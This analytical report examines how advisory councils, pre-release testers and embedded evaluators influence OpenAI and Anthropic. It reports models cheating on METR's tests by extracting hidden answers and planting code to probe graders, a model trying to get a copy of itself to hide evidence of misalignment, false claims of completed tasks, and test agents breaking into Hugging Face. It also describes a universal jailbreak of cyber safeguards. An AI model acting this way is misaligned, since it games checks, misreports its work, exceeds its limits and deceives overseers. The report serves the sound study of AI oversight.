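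In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without giving a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (reprinted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). OpenAI evidently still meant to launch it. Futurism understood from the Journal's mid-March investigation that the launch was about a month away.

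News broke on 26 March that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Business Today (2026) reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the erotic model was "on hold".

In early September, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. OpenAI has not announced a permanent cancellation. The change to the product is therefore level 2 on the scale of influence.

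### Why OpenAI shelved it

The council is one of several possible causes of OpenAI's decision, and the main evidence for its role is the reason the company eventually gave. Council members had warned about emotional dependence in January, and in March OpenAI said it needed to study emotional attachment. This suggests the council may have had some influence, but some employees had raised the same danger, and the lawsuits had made it hard for anyone at OpenAI to overlook.

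The timing is evidence against the council's influence. The first delay, from December to the first quarter, came before the January briefing. OpenAI then rejected the members' advice and kept working on the feature for about two more months. If the members persuaded executives, they did so slowly or with other people's help.

Errors in the age checks gave OpenAI a more concrete reason to wait. The system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to the Journal's report. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so that error rate would let roughly 12 million of them through. Even if only a small fraction looked for erotica, that would be a great many children. The system also misclassified adults, some of whom complained that ChatGPT treated them as teenagers.

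OpenAI also had trouble with the model. Its engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual material and now had to teach them to produce it. The Next Web reports that when they used training data with sexual content, the models also described illegal acts such as incest, which were hard to filter out. The company planned to allow only text at launch, which would have reduced the problem but not solved it.

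These technical difficulties explain a delay better than they explain the decision to shelve the feature. OpenAI could have continued to improve its filters, or asked users for identity documents. Better age checks also would not prevent adults from becoming dependent on the chatbot, which was one of the problems OpenAI said it wanted to study.

The Financial Times emphasised objections from employees and investors. Some staff questioned whether an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, had also raised concerns about adult mode before OpenAI dismissed her in early 2026, but the company kept the plan. OpenAI says it dismissed her over an allegation of discrimination, which she strongly denies, and that her objections played no part (TechRadar).

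Investors had more leverage. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors could not see why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* points to a recent example of the risk. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused an international scandal when people used it to make sexual images of real people, including minors. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, which is a reasonable inference, but neither OpenAI nor an investor has confirmed it.

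OpenAI's commercial priorities were changing at the same time. In the same week, it announced that it would close Sora, its video app, and executives were trying to drop what they called "side quests". Sriram's Reuters report mentions the focus on core products before the concerns of staff and investors. The change in priorities fits the early March delay particularly well, since OpenAI gave that reason then. But the company would presumably rather talk about priorities than admit that its advisers had found a product dangerous, and the change does not explain why OpenAI would need long-term research before returning to the idea.

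The causes probably reinforced one another. NDTV's summary of the Journal's report attributes the delay to competing priorities, internal caution and technical problems. Adult mode was expensive to make safe and offered little profit, so stopping it would not have taken a very strong objection. The council's warning may also have reached executives indirectly, because once the Journal had published the phrase "sexy suicide coach", any investor could see how a launch would look. OpenAI shelved the feature less than two weeks later, although the Financial Times' sources described an internal debate that had begun before the Journal's article appeared.

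The council scores 0 for adult mode because the public evidence would look much the same if it had never met. Level 2 is still quite plausible, since the product changed in the way the council's members wanted and for a reason close to theirs. The score would rise to 2 if minutes from March cited the council's advice, or if an executive said the advice had changed their mind. A launch plan from February that had already dropped the feature for lack of staff would be evidence against the council's influence.

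### When resignation and publicity work

A company that rejects private advice may still change its plans if the advisers' opposition could harm it. Resignation puts the most pressure on a company when it can't easily replace the people who leave. At Axon, nine of the board's 12 members resigned together, and the company could hardly have replaced them in a few days, since any candidate would have asked why they left. Access Now's exit from the Partnership on AI had much less force because it was one of more than 100 members.

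Expertise alone seldom makes an adviser irreplaceable, especially at a rich company. In the same month that it announced its council, OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress (OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025)). If one psychologist had resigned, the company could have found another. It would have struggled much more to explain why the whole council had resigned over an erotic chatbot while families were suing the company over suicides. Because the members were unanimous in January, they could have threatened to resign together, though there are no reports that they did.

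Employees can be harder to replace than advisers. Google kept its council for several days after Acquisti withdrew, but dissolved it when thousands of employees objected. The protest also shows that publicity can fail to affect products, since no Google product is known to have changed as a result.

Advisers also need to learn about a plan while the company can still easily abandon it. Axon's board had studied the police trial for a year but had little time to respond to the plan for schools. By the time its members could object in public, Smith had publicly backed the idea. Altman had similarly used X to commit to adult mode before the council's January briefing. If OpenAI had kept its original December launch date, the briefing would have come after the launch.

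Early notice is even more important when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. OpenAI could switch off a ChatGPT feature after a public outcry, but a resignation the day after the weights were published would come too late to undo the release.

The last condition is that advisers are free to speak. Axon's former members could describe their vote, the controls they had wanted and their attempt to stop the announcement, so readers could judge the dispute. The public learned of the OpenAI council's warning through unnamed sources, and learned only one memorable phrase and a broad outline, not the members' full reasoning or any conditions under which they might have accepted the feature.

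Silence about rejected advice can mislead the public. In April 2026, three months after OpenAI reportedly overrode its advisory council, Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety initiative, published notes saying that the council "guides OpenAI's ongoing work". A parent who read the notes might reasonably have been reassured that the company followed the council's advice on sexual content.

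Advisers can have good reasons to stay quiet. An adviser can resign only once, and the company may appoint a more agreeable replacement. A member of OpenAI's council who cared mostly about protections for teenagers could have decided that keeping influence over parental controls mattered more than a public dispute over erotica.

Council members would not have to choose between silence and resignation if they had a right to publish their disagreement. A company could agree in advance that whenever it overrules a majority of its council, the council may release a short statement with confidential details removed. The members could then keep advising on the next product, and the company would have to weigh the likely publicity before overruling them. Axon's board came close to such an arrangement with its planned public report on the drone trial, but the company announced its drones for schools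 before the board could finish the report.

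## Outside testing before release

OpenAI's advisory council could only comment on adult mode, but outside testers can try an unreleased model. They can give the developer a result to reproduce, such as a prompt that defeats a filter, which is harder to dismiss than an opinion. Their main handicap is that they often receive the model only a week or two before launch.

Most testers specialise. METR, a non-profit, measures how well AI systems carry out long technical tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release.

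### How a test runs

The tester first signs a contract with a confidentiality clause. The developer then provides access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, usually online so that the model stays on the company's computers. Some testers also get a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer every request. Without it, refusals could keep the tester from finding out what the model can do.

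SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biology filters turned off. It gave the model sets of difficult questions, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and computer tasks such as designing DNA fragments that would evade a supplier's screening software. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the checkpoints. The later checkpoint scored 52% on the virology test, higher than any of the human experts who had taken it.

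OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the virology test among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund supported that test, and the listing provides the evidence of use that was missing for the Fund. The Fund therefore scores a tentative 1 on the scale of influence.

METR gives models software tasks of very different lengths, measured by how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

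METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, which it did not verify. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR's assessment mainly concerned the next six months of development, because the dangers it studies can arise inside a company before any release. The finding of low risk supported the launch, but METR had not designed the test to determine whether the model should be launched.

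After the tests, the tester sends the company a draft to check for errors and confidential information. The company then summarises the findings in the system card. OpenAI shows testers these summaries before publication but has the final say over them, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's tests on GPT-5.5 was more favourable than SecureBio's own report. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the checkpoints had stronger guardrails than its previous leading model, but SecureBio described their behaviour as consistent with earlier OpenAI models. SecureBio also found that the model sometimes declined a protein-design task but then suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. OpenAI's summary mentions the high refusal rate on these tasks but not this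 flaw. SecureBio may have revised its wording after OpenAI wrote the summary, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI softened the findings.

### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels of access for outside testers. Each combines a way of examining the model with a certain amount of information and time:

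- **AL1, or black-box access**, lets testers send requests and read the answers and the model's written reasoning. They can use helpful-only versions and turn filters off, but the company gives them only limited information about training and its own tests. They have at least 20 working days. They can identify obvious dangers and give basic assurance, which may be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2, or grey-box access**, also lets testers train the model further on their own data, see the probabilities behind its choice of words and see how the filters respond. The company describes its own testing methods in detail. Testers can estimate more reliably how much a determined user could get out of the model, which suits a release with a significant jump in capability.
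- **AL3, or white-box access**, opens up the model's internal workings, the filters themselves and the company's full test reports, for more than 20 working days. Testers can look for abilities that the model hides in ordinary tests and check whether the company's safety claims are correct.

Charnock and colleagues recommend AL3 for cases such as a very large jump in capability or a deployment decision that depends on the results. But they found no outside tester that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. A tester with AL1 access can still prove that a model is dangerous, since one working jailbreak shows that a filter can fail. Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because the tester may have missed the right prompt.

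A tester with deeper access could leak a developer's trade secrets or details that would help attackers, and supervising a long test takes up its staff's time. The developer may also change the model during those 20 days and release a version that differs from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already manage these risks well enough to offer AL2.

The minimum of 20 working days comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Testers have often had much less.

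### How many days were left

The table shows how long developers had to respond to outside tests of five models.

| Model | Tester | First access | Findings or end of testing | Release | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | Preliminary results on 1 August | 7 August | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 22 September 2025 | Some time that week | 29 September | Fewer than 7 |
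| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | Draft report on 14 November | 19 November | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 13 November 2025 | Testing ended about 20 November | 24 November | About 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | Access ended on 9 April | 23 April | Up to 14 |

The dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5 come mainly from the testers' reports and the system card. Most of the others come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked. The Future of Life Institute also gives 22 September as the date the UK institute got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

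For Sonnet 4.5, the institute had to run its tests and report to Anthropic within five working days. Apollo Research also had less than a week. Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, which it compared with its own. Anthropic would have had time to add a warning to the system card or adjust a filter, but hardly enough to retrain the model and have the institute test it again.

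METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how quickly the time available in a longer test can shrink. METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November, and OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that this was the final version. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent its draft on Friday 14 November, and OpenAI released the model on Wednesday 19 November. That gave OpenAI's staff two full working days, enough to correct the draft or investigate a surprising result, but not to train a safer model.

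OpenAI had up to two weeks between SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and the model's release. That might have been enough time to train a new filter, since Anthropic trained one and brought Fable 5 back less than three weeks after Amazon reported a jailbreak. The released GPT-5.5 differed slightly from the checkpoints SecureBio tested, so OpenAI might have changed it in response to the findings. But OpenAI doesn't describe any such change, and SecureBio's findings score 0.

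The developer could have delayed release in every case simply by deciding to, but the tester first needs enough evidence to justify a delay. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo hadn't found the model unsafe, but Anthropic evidently didn't require a conclusion from Apollo before releasing it.

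### What OpenAI says outside tests changed

On the day it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI published an article in which it promised to explain how outside assessments "have shaped deployment decisions". The article gives three main examples.

The best example of outside review before release concerns gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. To learn how dangerous an attacker could make the models through further training, OpenAI tried to do so itself and asked outsiders to review its methods. Over several weeks, the reviewers examined the results and recommended improvements. OpenAI changed the final training procedure for the test, recorded which recommendations it had accepted, and explained why it had rejected the others.

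METR, one of the reviewers, published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up in October 2025 (listed in METR's *Updates*). The review therefore scores a well-supported 1 for changing a test, since both the developer and a reviewer have given accounts of it. OpenAI does not claim that the improved test changed its decision to publish the weights.

In the second example, biologists tried to plan harmful projects with helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They scored how much the models would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI included the scores in its overall assessment for deployment, but it doesn't say what the biologists concluded or what it changed as a result. It also doesn't name the biologists, so readers can't ask them. This example scores 0.

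OpenAI also points to the outside tests of GPT-5, which covered subjects such as autonomy, deception and cyberattacks, but again it names no change that resulted. METR did publish its report, and found that modest further development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to cause the dangers it had studied. A result like that gives a company no reason to change its plans. It may have made executives more confident about releasing GPT-5, and a worse result might have stopped them, but there is no evidence that the tests changed the decision, so this case also scores 0.

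OpenAI has shown that outsiders changed how it tested one release, but not that they changed whether, when or to whom it released a model.

### The UK institute's jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute has a better claim to have changed a released product. Before GPT-5.5 launched, its experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different requests. It defeated the model's cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

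OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards before launch. The institute could not check whether the final version worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. This scores 1 because OpenAI changed a safeguard after a specific finding, even though no outsider confirmed that the repair worked.

A government institute could have more influence than other testers because it doesn't need a developer's money and the developer has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government. Charnock and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, design details and lists of known weaknesses, which is much more than testers with basic access receive.

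But other testing of GPT-5.5 suggests that the tester's independence was not the main reason for the fix. CAISI, also a government body, tested the model's biology and cyber capabilities, and OpenAI reported no change in response. OpenAI also ran its own campaigns with outside red-teamers, which it credits with confirming that later cyber safeguard settings resisted earlier jailbreaks.

The type of finding probably matters more. A jailbreak is a specific fault that engineers can reproduce and repair. A high capability score leaves executives with the harder question of how much risk is acceptable, which they can answer by pointing to existing safeguards. Some behavioural problems also have no quick fix. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published the result in the system card but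 did not mention a fix. Apollo had not found a substantially greater risk of catastrophic harm from scheming, so OpenAI had little reason to delay the launch.

Independence should matter most when a developer doesn't want to act. The jailbreak is a poor test of its effect, because OpenAI presumably wanted to fix a safeguard it was about to advertise.

### METR's doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a reliable measurement because the model cheated so often. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work.

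The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if METR discarded the attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate only from about 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

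METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement, the most serious level in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion is reasonable, but METR had to rely more on OpenAI's evidence because its own test had failed.

METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI had noticed incidents during internal use and told METR about them, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But it warned that a later model might seem better behaved only because it had learned to avoid detection. METR argued that a traditional pre-release test could not rule this out, because that would require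 deep access to the company's internal systems, which some evaluators now gain by working inside the company.

OpenAI released Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June, the day METR published its summary. METR had not called for a delay, and there is no evidence that its doubts led OpenAI to limit the release. R&D World reported that OpenAI's system card included a warning about cheating and fabricated research results. METR may have contributed to that warning, but OpenAI already knew about such behaviour from its own incidents, so the evaluation scores 0.

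The limited release did allow further testing before Sol became generally available. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that it tested the biology safeguards only after the limited release began. Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models on the same test refuse more than 90%. OpenAI later described the safeguards at general release as its most robust to date. SecureBio would score 1 if its result had led OpenAI to strengthen the biology filters, but SecureBio doesn't claim this in its report.

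### Payment and permission to publish

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models as compensation, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but does accept free access and model usage from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

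A tester that refuses payment still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. If one of its reports embarrasses the developer, the tester may get a later start or a less useful version the next time.

The contracts also give OpenAI a lot of control over publication. Under the excerpts OpenAI has published, testers may use their results in research papers only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. OpenAI treats an unreleased model's outputs, and anything the tester discovers by using it, as confidential. Once the model is public, testers can run new tests on the released version and publish the results freely. But the contract also covers unreleased snapshots, so a tester might never get permission to describe a fault it found only in an early snapshot.

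The contract's terms are confidential too, apart from what OpenAI chooses to disclose. In one excerpt, some confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets. By then a developer would probably have replaced the model.

METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential material and not judge METR's conclusions. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation of Sol as "robust formal oversight".

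METR nevertheless defends the arrangement as a way to develop outside testing without the friction of formal oversight. Companies may well share more with a tester they trust to protect their secrets. But the public has to trust METR's account of what OpenAI did not change, and a less candid tester might not mention the review.

### How eight companies compare

The Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight companies, using one model from each. It found no mention of such testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The other five companies differed in what they allowed.

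Google DeepMind gave outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro three to five weeks, while OpenAI gave testers of GPT-5 two to three weeks. The longer test did not mean that the public learned more. Google DeepMind did not name the testers, and its own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. OpenAI named its testers, gave some of them helpful-only versions and let them publish after review.

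xAI reported giving unnamed testers a helpful-only version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, also reported giving outsiders a helpful-only model and said that they could publish without its approval after release. Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers, so the comparison partly reflects how generously each company described itself.

The companies also differed on whether they completed outside safety tests before deploying a model broadly to their own employees. xAI and Z.ai reported that they had, while OpenAI completed the tests for GPT-5 only afterwards.

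## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with continuing access to its internal systems or staff. These evaluators could raise a problem long before anyone sets a launch date. By contrast, an outside tester who gets a model two weeks before launch sees little of how the company trained it or already uses it. Anthropic has so far done much more than OpenAI to keep its promise.

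### The Hugging Face attack and the September promises

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. A safety review timed to a public launch could easily have come too late, because the attack happened during an internal test.

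OpenAI let outsiders investigate, but only briefly. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

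In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported. Anthropic also promised independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* places his pledge in the context of Anthropic's announcement and public alarm about the Hugging Face attack.

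Reuters noted that AI companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. If so, the host companies may not expect evaluators to delay anything.

### The terms METR accepted earlier in 2026

METR already had some experience of working closely with developers. Its *Featured Research* lists several such projects from the first half of 2026, including an attempt to find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. The largest was the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR wanted to know whether companies' internal AI agents might start operating without permission.

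Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, along with non-public information on how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose before it wrote the public report. METR assessed the companies, not particular models, and did not tie the assessment to any release.

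The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

But any company could leave the pilot before it approved the use of its information, for example if it disliked its private report, and readers would never know it had taken part. The public therefore can't tell whether the four named companies were the only ones that started.

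Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were left out without a note in the text.

METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with companies affected the project. This dependence was one reason for the silent exit, and it made METR slower to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

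Leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions. But an evaluator that didn't need its hosts' goodwill might have kept investigating until it could defend or reject the claim. The missing comparisons between companies are a bigger loss, because a company that came last would have had a strong reason to improve. METR does not link the report to a change in any deployment, so the report scores 0 on the scale of influence.

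### Anthropic's arrangement of 15 October

Outside reviewers' right to publish was a major point of dispute in the negotiations that followed the September promises. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

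Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff can talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

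Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only organisation in the highest of three tiers:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
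- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have similar publication rights and the access of an employee.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The company named four conditions for a good outside evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. METR meets the financial side of independence fairly well, since it refuses payment from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees. SecureBio is not yet free to publish, because Anthropic can still stop it from releasing its findings. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights after the current review.

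Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR's access is comparable, but it lacks an examiner's authority. Anthropic chose METR, which cannot order it to do anything, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner, who works for an agency that can order the bank to change.

### METR's study of AI research at Anthropic

METR's most important study from inside Anthropic was already under way when Amodei published his essay. It measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because if each model helps build the next one sooner, the company has less time to check each model before relying on it.

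In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's analysis of this question in the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions. Anthropic's argument also relied heavily on evidence it had not published, and METR did not review whether the company was right to withhold it.

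For the new study, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

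Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Possible explanations include that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that Anthropic trains its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

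The most dramatic evidence came from informal polls on the company's internal Slack, where employees reported working up to 12 times faster with the latest model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees had given them with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's speed.

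The study shows the value of access to internal models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A system card had put the acceleration at 1.7, but it did not cover all the newest models. METR's figure was higher because it included them. A tester who received only models about to launch would have underestimated the trend.

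The estimate warrants caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also sceptical. Some critics said the public version lacked rigour, and some pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing faster than its capabilities. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Both sides could be partly right, since companies also use computing power for experiments and to run models for their own staff.

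### What METR found in the private risk report

Anthropic had also let METR read the private version of its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version, in which Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall effect could plausibly exceed two times.

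METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated how much progress was speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

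The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a sign that the company needs stronger protections. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by this point the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Crossing the threshold can also make an outside review of its risk report mandatory.

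METR's estimates don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. A strict reader of the policy might say that this falls short, but a looser reader could say that AI has helped to double the pace. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and the policy and thought the threshold had apparently been crossed. Anthropic had been slightly more cautious a few days earlier, when it told prospective investors in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

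Outsiders need embedded evaluators for findings like this. Nobody outside could have noticed the difference in tone without seeing both versions, and METR published its criticism even though it depended on Anthropic for access.

### The redactions

METR could publish its main conclusions freely but not all the evidence for them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

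The agreement for this study let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the predefined categories announced on 15 October allow, so the study is not a fair test of the newer terms. Those terms might not have made much difference, though, because Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, and in October it again described details of computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

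The redactions probably matter less inside Anthropic than outside it. Anthropic's executives already have the evidence and can judge whether METR read it correctly. A regulator, journalist or worried customer has to rely on METR's judgement, which METR admits is not ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence. The redactions therefore make it harder for outsiders to use the study to press Anthropic for a change.

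### Anthropic's reply and the November pause

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to reach them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check the work. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. METR would be well placed to comment on this under the October terms.

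He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how it measured up to its safety policy, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security. News that Anthropic was pausing general releases broke on 30 November. Amodei said the pause was needed so that safety measures could keep up with development.

METR's study may have contributed to the pause, which followed less than a month later and had a closely related justification. But Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, before METR finished its work. Anthropic had also warned investors about the threshold before METR published. McCandlish's reply suggests that he already believed most of what the study found.

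A pause in general release also doesn't directly address the problem METR studied. The acceleration comes from models that Anthropic uses internally, and the company could keep using them to build their successors without selling them.

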